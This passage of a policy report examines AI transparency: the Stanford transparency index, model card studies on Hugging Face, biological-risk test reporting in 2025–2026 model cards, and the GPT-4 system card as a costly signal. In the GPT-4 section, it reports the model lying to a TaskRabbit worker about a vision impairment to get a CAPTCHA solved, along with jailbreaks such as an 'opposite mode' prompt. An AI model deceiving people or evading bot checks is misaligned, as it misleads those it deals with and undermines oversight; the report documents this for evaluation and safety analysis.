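The set of companies also changed. Five of the 14 scored in 2024 dropped out, including that year's top scorer, and four new ones were added. The five had averaged about 63, while the newcomers averaged about 22. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the mean fell only from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the drop in the overall average. However, a 31-point gain by IBM partly offset the decline among the others, and the median of the nine fell from 55 to 41.

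These nine companies faced the same new questions, so their scores are good evidence that they differ more in openness than they did. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 apart in 2025. The scores are much weaker evidence of how much any one company's openness changed. Mistral lost the most points, but the researchers scored one of its open-weight models in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Mistral had also stopped preparing its own report. Companies that leave the report to the researchers score about half as much on average, partly because some of the answers are not public.

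Comparing what companies disclosed on the same subject in both years is a better test. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs put the size of its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens, the small units into which models divide text, in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The 2024 standard, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, required only one significant figure to earn the point for data size.

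OpenAI's o3 system card also had far less than its GPT-4 system card on how human reviewers and automated systems enforced the company's usage rules. So some companies did become more secretive, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much.

### Whether being scored changes what companies do

The strongest evidence that the index leads companies to disclose more comes from its second edition. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during the process, which added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21 Labs, scored on the same model and indicators as in the first edition, rose from 25 points to 75 and released its first model card for that model during the process.

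Part of the overall rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 the companies supplied the information and could point to documents the researchers might have missed. The figure of 16.6 is not affected by this change because it counts only information that was not public before.

The new information varied in value. The company Writer disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about a tool for detecting machine-written text, which it had withdrawn because it was inaccurate. Many of the new disclosures about labor were statements by companies that they had not used outside workers to prepare data.

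The six companies new to the index in 2024 scored only about a point less than the eight that had been scored before. This suggests that an earlier poor score mattered less than a direct request with specific questions and a promise to publish the answers, so the index's effect depends on companies agreeing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the energy and carbon figures it had given the year before.

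The 2025 edition still led some companies to disclose new information. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now disclose such measures, some because of the index. But the index provides no evidence that a rival company or government acted on the information.

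### What 100 model cards cover

*AI Transparency Atlas*, also from December 2025, counts the topics covered in 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% covered safety tests, and about 60% covered bias or unsuitable uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Many of the cards that raised safety or bias did so only in passing.

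The high figure for computing requirements is consistent with the low scores in the Stanford index because a card can cover the topic by describing hardware, while Stanford asks how much computing power, energy and water the developer used.

The 100 cards used 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. A regulator or buyer comparing many cards therefore cannot simply look up the same section in each.

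Three language models also scored the public documentation of 50 models for the Atlas, deciding each score by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. xAI scored about 80%, near the top, but had tied for last place in the Stanford index. This is partly because the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, while Stanford weights all its questions equally and devotes a third of them to inputs. xAI's documents may also have improved, since the Atlas reviewed Grok 4.1 and Stanford scored the older Grok 3.

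The automated judges may also have scored too high. Stanford's own AI agent sometimes cited irrelevant passages as evidence of disclosure, and the researchers had to check its findings by hand.

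## Biological-risk tests in three model reports of 2025

The Stanford index showed that few companies publish risk tests that others could repeat. Even when outsiders cannot repeat a test, a good description may let an expert judge whether the result supports the company's safety claim. Biology is a useful area to check for such descriptions, because developers rely on biological-risk tests when they decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

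### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how cards, which they call model reports, should describe chemical and biological tests. McCaslin worked independently, and the other seven authors came from METR, Stanford, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the AI governance research organization GovAI. They revised their drafts after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies.

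The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model answers for a score. It does not cover red teaming or uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories:

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the score that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
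| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested, safeguards switched on, methods used to draw out its ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results |

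At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some apply only when people grade the answers and others only when a model does.

For each criterion, a developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a full point for also meeting all or most of the additional requirements. For example, reporting a margin of error with its confidence level earns half a point for uncertainty. To get the full point, the developer must also say how many times it ran the test.

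McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence in one place, so the information has to be in the card itself. A developer that leaves out the experts' scores loses credit even if the test's designers published them elsewhere. They also consider a card insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full credit on any criterion. This rule is demanding, but they found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of the criteria.

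STREAM grades only the description of a test. A developer could earn full marks for a thorough account of a badly designed test, and a high score does not mean that the model is safe.

### How the three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had helped to write STREAM. The companies published their reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so they could not have written them to fit the standard. Google's report came last, months after people could first use the model.

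Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that Meta had published no quantitative results for its tests. The comparison therefore shows how the more open companies reported their tests, but is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

For most tests, two analysts separately compared the company's account with each criterion, noted the passages that supported their judgment and wrote a short explanation. Only one analyst did this for the Gemini report, because time was short. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. They sent their judgments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

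| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | April 16, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | June 27, 2025 |
| Criteria met at least partly | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | At most 11 of 23 for any test | At most 5 of 19 for any test |
| Format of the virology test | Choose one answer | Choose every correct answer | Choose one answer |
| Experts' scores on the virology test | Given | Given | Missing |
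| Labeled margins of error on the virology test | Missing | Missing | Given |

OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, met more criteria than its account of a set of long questions on biological risk. Google's fullest accounts met a smaller share of the criteria than either. These counts are generous because they include criteria that a company met only in part.

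Companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part, and for eight of those, at least one met it in full. Google's report, the weakest overall, was the only one with labeled margins of error for the virology test. Such margins help readers avoid mistaking chance differences for progress. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

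None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues drew particular attention to three of these gaps:

- a sample question from the test
- a full account of elicitation
- the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion about danger

Anthropic reported that a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions" had 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps involved in making them, but it gave no sample question. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, and those abilities have very different implications for risk. Publishing one question, with the pathogen's name removed, would have made this much clearer.

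A missing account of elicitation is a problem mainly when a company reports a low score. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. In the second case, a more patient attacker might get better results than the company did.

The third gap makes a conclusion hard to challenge. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher rating. OpenAI had internal thresholds but did not publish all of them. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may want to weigh the evidence as a whole, but suggest that it publish a non-binding example of results that would worry it. A later complaint about the same gap was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what would have crossed its next biological threshold.

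Reed and colleagues acknowledge that other reviewers could score some criteria differently, and three reports are a small sample. Their main findings are less open to dispute because any reader can check whether a report contains a sample question.

### A virology test in two formats

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to solve problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI used a version in which the model had to choose one correct answer. In the version that SecureBio recommends, the model must pick out every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI's report compared o3 with an earlier model, o1, and found no difference. SecureBio later tested both on the recommended version and found a gain of nine points:

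| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Choose every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

The easier format can fail to show an improvement because a model may only need to pick the statement that looks best, and it gets no extra credit for understanding why the others are right or wrong. The harder format requires the model to judge every statement.

Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole question right about 35% of the time. If its accuracy on each statement rises to 85%, that figure rises to about 44%. The same small improvement might change very few answers in the single-answer version.

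A test can also stop measuring progress long before models score 100%, for instance because some questions contain errors. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached such a limit at 59%.

Format may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions, and it reported no margins of error. It had an excuse for using the easier version, because SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI was careful with another test, ProtocolQA, clearly explaining that it had changed the format from multiple-choice to open-answer.

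Still, an expert with only the o3 report would probably have concluded that OpenAI's new model was no better than the old one at solving problems in a virology laboratory. The report disclosed both scores and the answer format, but readers could not tell from these how the models would do on the harder version of the test.

### Scores without a human comparison

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six sets of biological and chemical questions. The new model did somewhat better on each, but readers could not tell whether any of these scores was high enough to be worrying. A score below that of human experts can help to rule out a danger, but further tests are needed if the model outscores them.

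Reed and colleagues added experts' scores that other researchers had already published. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six sets and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google could have included these scores with little effort, and they make its results look more serious.

The added comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, which exaggerates the model's advantage. And a strong result on written questions does not show that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work. The experts' scores give readers a reason to ask for more evidence, but they do not establish how dangerous the model was.

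McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can hide how much small increases in capability add up. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a company can keep reporting small changes while the models pass the level of human experts.

### The case for withholding details

Companies have good reasons to leave some details out. An attacker could learn what to do from a full set of questions and answers on biological weapons. Even a report without instructions might draw attention to a method that few people had considered. Publishing the questions can also make the test unreliable for later models.

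The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, proposed a way to divide this information in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three levels:

| Tier | Who would receive the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main results, limitations |
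| Trusted network | Relevant government agencies, selected researchers, other developers | Full descriptions of threats, detailed methods and interpretation, ways testers enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data, private question sets |

The tier can depend on the result. For example, a company would normally name the model it tested, but might withhold the name if the test revealed a weakness that attackers could use. It could share the details more widely after fixing the weakness or after a set time, such as 12 months.

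The Forum's guidance weakens some of the excuses for the gaps in the 2025 reports. The Forum recommended that companies publish one question from each benchmark, with dangerous details removed, and thought that publishing human baselines would probably not add to the danger. All three companies released their reports after this advice, but none included a sample question. Publishing one question is also much less likely to spoil a test than publishing all of them.

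Elicitation is a harder case. Details of how testers enhanced a model could help an attacker get more out of it and may have commercial value, but outsiders need them to judge whether a low score reflects the model's real limits. The Forum placed these details in the middle tier, while noting that many experts wanted them to be public.

Some experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Readers then need to know how hard the testers looked for it. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a company may have better grounds to publish only the overall rating. This could frustrate a rival government, because it would get the least detail about the models that most worried it.

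STREAM lets a developer leave secret details out of the card without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's attestation about them in the card. For instance, an institute could confirm, without revealing the testers' prompts, that they made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities.

Attestation helps only readers who trust the outside party. A British or American institute may satisfy an American customer, but a Chinese official could reasonably doubt its statement about an American model. The outside party also needs enough access to do more than repeat what the company told it. The same need arises when outsiders review Anthropic's risk reports.

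### Better reporting in 2026

Some 2026 cards are much better on the points that made the virology scores hard to interpret. In September, OpenAI reported testing GPT-6 Astra on 322 virology questions in SecureBio's preferred format. The card gives the average score of 36 experts, 22.1%, and sets a threshold of 31%, roughly the level the best fifth of them reached. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%.

OpenAI also explained that a model may look less capable than it is if it refuses to answer dangerous questions, so the company calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a success. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, moving it above the 80% threshold.

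The card explains how these results led to a rating. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests for the High level, although OpenAI thought two of these tests might have become too easy to be useful. The company rated the model High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies could change the rating. The card still gives little detail about elicitation, mentioning prompts and supporting software without saying exactly what the testers used.

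Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same virology test and reported a score of 58%, with the experts' average as its threshold. It also disclosed that it had changed how it ran the test. Under the old method, Claude Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 had scored 56%. Under the new one, they scored 55% and 59%, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic considered the differences too small to matter, and readers could check the figures behind that judgment.

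Anthropic was less clear about which version of Mythos 5.1 it had tested. It states in one passage that all the evaluations used the final version, but in another that several biology scores came from an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably compare the model's 58% with GPT-6 Astra's 55.8%, even though both companies used the same test. Anthropic also referred readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of its tests, for which it would lose credit under STREAM.

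Neither company mentions STREAM in its account of the virology test. The companies may have improved their reports for other reasons, and OpenAI attributes its choice of format to SecureBio's advice. Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon drew complaints that many of its scores were hard to interpret, so better reporting has not become universal.

Outside testers now publish some of the missing details. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It reported that the later version scored 52.0% on the virology test, with a margin of 0.3 points, at least ten runs and no refusals. The model outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio gave more detail about how it obtained this score than the o3 report gives for its 59%.

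SecureBio sometimes accepts money from developers to cover its costs, but it discloses the funding and does not let payment depend on the results. Under its published rules, developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not conceal poor results. It also keeps some questions secret from outsiders and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the other questions to see whether the model may have learned the answers.

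These rules do not prove that SecureBio's reports are accurate, but it has published results that were awkward for a developer. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%.

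## Model cards on Hugging Face and what users gain from them

Most people who open a model card want to know whether the model will do the job they have in mind. Most of the evidence about these readers comes from Hugging Face, the main public site for downloadable models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.67 million public models there on February 28, 2026. A card on the site is a text file that appears on the model's page, and the card's author decides what goes into it.

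### What developers had written by 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022, and found that 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, had model cards. These models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. (The paper's main text gives the share with cards as 44.2%, but a figure caption has the correct 42.8%.)

To see what the cards covered, the researchers searched them for keywords, such as mentions of carbon dioxide for environmental impact.

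| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model, but few said how well it worked or where it failed, which is what users most need to know. After adjusting for model type, the share of cards with a limitations section fell by nearly 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section rose by about 0.2 points.

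Liang and colleagues found only 639 sections on environmental impact, and 542 of them came from tools that train a model and fill in part of its card automatically. A program can record a figure such as carbon emissions, but it cannot easily explain what a developer was worried about. Energy figures are still scarce. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined machine-readable lists of what goes into a model and found energy consumption in only 19 of them.

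In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked 132 model documents by hand against 22 yes-or-no questions, because a keyword search cannot distinguish useful passages from vague ones. Fifty of the documents came from popular models on Hugging Face. Only 32% of the 132 documents covered unsuitable uses of the model, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements to support what they said about ethics. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as documents on GitHub that never mentioned model cards. Hugging Face labels the text on every model's page a "Model Card", but the label seems to have had little effect on what developers wrote.

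Two of the cards show how much quality varied. One described a Dutch language model without specifying whether it was meant for news, reviews or social media posts. The other described an Nvidia model that detects people, bags and faces in images, and listed conditions in which the model might fail, including dim light, objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels and objects more than 20% hidden. Someone planning to put cameras in a dark warehouse could decide against the Nvidia model after reading its card.

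### Adding cards to 42 models

The most popular models had longer cards. The cards may have attracted users, but developers with many users also have more reason to write good cards. Liang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by adding cards themselves and tracking downloads.

The researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All dated from 2021 or 2022 and had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards took about 40 minutes each and averaged about 600 words. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, it picked 92 similar models at random and left their cards unchanged.

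The researchers then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each upload. They divided each model's downloads by its average before the upload, so a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the new cards. Suppose that models with new cards rise from 100 downloads a week to 130, while the comparison models rise from 100 to 110. The first group gained 30, but 10 of those would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the cards is 20:

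(130 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 20

The researchers' equation has four terms: the comparison group's starting level (100 in the example), the initial gap between the groups (0), the change in the comparison group (10), and the extra change in the models with new cards (20). Only the last term measures the effect of the cards. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had added any cards.

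| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | Not statistically significant |

The new cards had no visible effect in the first batch. In the second, downloads rose significantly more than in the comparison group (p = 0.01), but the interval is wide, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The 29% is also the change in downloads for the models with new cards, before subtracting any change in the comparison group.

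The small number of models is a likelier reason for the different results than the Thanksgiving holiday. In the batch of 16, a few models that happened to be catching on could account for much of the rise. Liang and colleagues suggest that the holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. The researchers describe the overall effect as a "moderate increase", although the increase appeared only in the smaller batch. They give no combined estimate for all 42 models and call for larger studies.

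### Downloads and trust

Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence that cards help people trust the right models. If a hospital reads about a model's limits and decides not to use it, the card has been useful even though it prevented a download. A well-written card could also attract people to a model that is worse than its competitors. To measure warranted trust, researchers would have to test whether readers chose models that suited their needs, which Liang and colleagues did not do.

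Download counts also include automated requests from scripts and applications, so they do not measure how many people chose a model. Users can "like" a model they appreciate, but Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Because people can sort models by downloads, a popular model is easier to find and may become more popular for that reason alone.

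Wu and colleagues compared popular and unpopular models in a set of 66,909 that were at least six months old, were fairly large and had at least two likes. The median card had 451 words for models in the top 10% by downloads and 234 words for those in the bottom 80%. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and software. These details help people get a model running but do not show whether it is safe for a particular use. The researchers did not claim that longer cards cause popularity, and they could not fully account for developers' reputations.

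### The most popular models in 2026

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11. They found that 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with a model.

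The figure for safety fields may be too high if it rests on the researchers' keyword search, which treated any word beginning with "capabilit" as a reference to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A card that mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" would therefore have counted as one of the 256 that touched on these dangers.

Chae and colleagues also found that many safety sections gave only general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested it or what had made its safeguards fail. Developers seldom disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's output. Users may need that information to understand why a model refuses some requests and accepts others, because this behavior can carry over from the other model.

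Outsiders can test these downloadable models more easily than a closed one such as Claude. Such testing matters because earlier research cited by Chae and colleagues found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what others got using the models. But a user who reads a card to save time is unlikely to repeat the developer's tests, and a vague safety claim gives them nothing definite to test.

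Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords in model cards. The developer's identity was a better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Heavy use alone does not seem to lead developers to write more about safety.

This appears to conflict with *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 123,013 Hugging Face cards for models linked to scientific papers and found that more popular models had more complete cards. But Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500 models, all very popular, and counted words about safety rather than judging overall completeness. Bhat and colleagues also found no significant difference between the 100 most-downloaded models and the next 270. The most likely explanation is that well-known models have better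 cards than obscure ones, but popularity is only weakly related to card quality among well-known models.

Zhang and colleagues also found that text-generation models, by far the most common type in their data, tended to have less complete cards. They cite an analysis of two million models in which documentation quality declined as developers relied more on templates and automatically generated text. The fact that nearly all of the top 500 models have cards is therefore weak evidence of progress across the site.

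### What readers make of a card

Interviews give a better idea of what people learn from a card than download counts do. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed ten experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics, then 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had not studied machine learning, statistics or computer science at university.

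The analysts thought aloud as they read a real Hugging Face card for a sentiment analysis model, which labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who gave the right answer were unsure of it. The developers had adapted the model from another one, which added to the confusion because readers had to combine information from two cards.

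Readers were also impatient, and one analyst expected to give up after 30 to 40 seconds if the information was hard to find. Even the short cards on Hugging Face can take longer than that to read. These analysts worked with models regularly, so government officials with less experience would probably struggle more.

The sections on ethics fared worst. One expert called statements about bias a "cop-out" because they didn't explain where the bias was. An analyst wondered how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another thought "bias" was a technical term about how closely a model fits its training data, unrelated to discrimination.

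Crisan and colleagues then showed the analysts an interactive card of their own design. Readers could type in sentences, see how the model labeled them and disagree with the result. They could also compare the model's accuracy for sentences about different groups, with a warning when a group had too few examples for a reliable score. The warning was needed because one expert in the earlier interviews had thought the model did well on a group until they noticed how small the sample was.

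Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to understand, and 15 expected to use something like it in their daily work. One liked being able to test the model instead of taking the developer's word for it. Another thought cards would mainly help rule out unsuitable models. Crisan and colleagues call this attitude "productive skepticism". A reader who has it neither dismisses the model nor trusts it too readily, which is closer to warranted trust than a rise in downloads is.

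The setup of the comparison favored the new card, however, because the analysts always saw the ordinary card first and the researchers demonstrated their own design before asking for opinions. Some of the improvement could have come from practice or politeness. The analysts also only described what they would do at work, and nobody observed them doing it.

Much of the benefit came from plain language and a clear layout, which developers could add to an ordinary card with little effort. Ethics remained difficult to address even in the new format. Only four analysts thought its examples could prompt discussion of ethics, and two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety would give users a false sense of security.

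### Why good documentation is hard to produce

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 empirical studies, including the interviews and the Hugging Face study from 2022. They work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy organization. They identified four ways in which documentation is supposed to help:

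- People who build on a model learn what it is suitable for.
- Teams with different expertise can discuss its risks.
- Writers and readers think about its ethical effects.
- Developers work more carefully and leave records that others can audit.

The first of these depends on accurate documents, but the people who write them often gain little from doing so. Employers tend to reward staff for finishing products, so under pressure staff may leave questions blank or copy text written for a different system. If they leave the writing until the end, they may have forgotten why they made certain decisions.

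Within a company, many colleagues skim a document and then arrange a meeting with the developers, which can make up for a poor document. Someone who downloads another organization's model usually cannot do this, so gaps in a card matter more on Hugging Face than inside the company that built the model.

Evidence on whether documentation prompts ethical reflection is mixed. In one experiment that Winecoff and Bogen describe, people given documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognized similar concerns when the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to decide how to address them. Staff may also lack the authority to act. In another case from the review, people at a company knew that racial identity was complex, but the company still sorted race into mutually exclusive categories.

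Automation could save time and keep documents current, and many practitioners want more of it. But the reasons for a decision usually have to come from the people who made it. If staff neglect those explanations while software updates the rest, the information most useful for judging risks may become outdated first.

Only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence of how they worked in practice. For most of the others, including the original model card, researchers had shown only that someone could fill in the form for an example. Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance, and most of the studies they reviewed covered a single point in time. Companies could provide some of the missing evidence by testing different forms of documentation on their own staff and publishing the results.

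## The GPT-4 system card as a signal of intent

A system card can influence people who will never use the model, because it gives them some idea of what kind of company made it. A developer that pays for months of testing and then publishes the faults it found may convince regulators, customers and rivals that it takes safety seriously. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card became the best-known test of this idea after three researchers argued that the card had not worked very well as a signal.

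### What OpenAI published in March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* is about 30 pages long, excluding references and appendices. It covers 12 areas of risk, including false statements, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons and a faster race between developers. It does not cover the model's ability to interpret images or the effects of further training by customers.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers that month. More than 50 experts from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education took part, and the system card names 41 of them. OpenAI acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that these ties had probably influenced how they judged risks and probed the model's politics. The company had also designed and tested most of its safeguards in English, so a reader in Beijing could learn little from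 the card about how safely the model would behave in Chinese.

OpenAI printed answers from two versions of the model to show what safety training had changed. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had few safeguards, and GPT-4-launch was the version for the public. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, GPT-4-early offered suggestions and GPT-4-launch refused. Some failures remained after the training. When a tester wanted an antisemitic statement reworded so that Twitter would not remove it, GPT-4-launch wrote a formal statement of dislike for followers of Judaism. Users could also get racist answers by telling the model to reply in an "opposite mode".

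OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. On one test, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. To compare the two versions of GPT-4 with each other, readers had mainly the printed examples, which OpenAI said it had cherry-picked. Readers could see from these that training had changed some answers, but not how often it had done so.

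The tests for dangerous abilities were basic by the standards of 2026. Testers compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about weapons and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research, though its longer answers were often wrong. GPT-4 could explain security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The model was ineffective at these tasks. In one test, it asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. OpenAI disclosed that ARC had not tested the final model, which was better at solving problems, and had not been able to train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote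 that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the danger, but released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests.

OpenAI also asked forecasters how its launch plans would affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and seeking less publicity would slow the race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of this concern, and did not delay the launch by another six months. It also evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability but gave the subject only a few sentences and did not explain its method. Andrew Reddie, who commented on drafts of the card, co-wrote the proceedings later that year that proposed cards as confidence-building measures.

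### When a signal separates careful developers from careless ones

Careful and careless developers both have reason to say that they are careful. The theory of costly signals explains when an outsider can tell them apart. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, traces the idea to work by Spence in 1973. A job applicant's qualifications are informative if a capable person can obtain them with less effort than someone who is not capable. A signal that takes everyone the same effort doesn't help an outsider tell the senders apart.

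For a card to separate the two kinds of developer, the benefit of being believed must be greater than the careful developer's cost and less than the careless one's:

careful developer's cost < benefit of being believed < careless developer's cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for care is worth $10 million to a developer and that a card costs $2 million to produce. If nobody can check the card, a careless developer can make up its results and pay the same $2 million. Both kinds of developer gain $8 million by publishing, so both publish. A reader who thought that half of developers were careful has no reason to change that estimate after seeing a card.

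Now suppose that outsiders have a 60% chance of exposing a careless developer's false statements, and that exposure costs $20 million in lost customers and lawsuits. The careless developer's expected cost rises to $14 million:

2 + (0.60 × 20) = 14

A careful developer can also make an honest mistake that looks like a lie. If the chance of this is 5%, its expected cost is $3 million:

2 + (0.05 × 20) = 3

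| | Careful developer's cost | Benefit of being believed | Careless developer's cost | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check the card | $2 million | $10 million | $2 million | Both |
| Outsiders are likely to expose false statements | $3 million | $10 million | $14 million | Only the careful developer |

In this example, the chance of exposure has to be above 40% to deter the careless developer. Making the card longer does not help, because it raises both developers' costs equally. AI makes length an even weaker signal because it makes text easier to produce, and OpenAI used GPT-4 itself for summarizing and copyediting when it wrote the card.

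The signal can also fail if being believed is worth too much. If it were worth $30 million, the careless developer would publish despite an expected cost of $14 million. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises this problem for governments. An aggressive government that expected AI to give it overwhelming power over its rivals would make almost any sacrifice to look restrained until it had that power.

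### Four kinds of cost

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions* through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They applied four types of costly signal from international relations research to AI. The types differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost. The military examples below come from earlier scholars whom Patell and Guest discuss, except for the public promise, which is Patell and Guest's own example.

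| Type | When the sender pays | Example between states | Example for AI in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|---|
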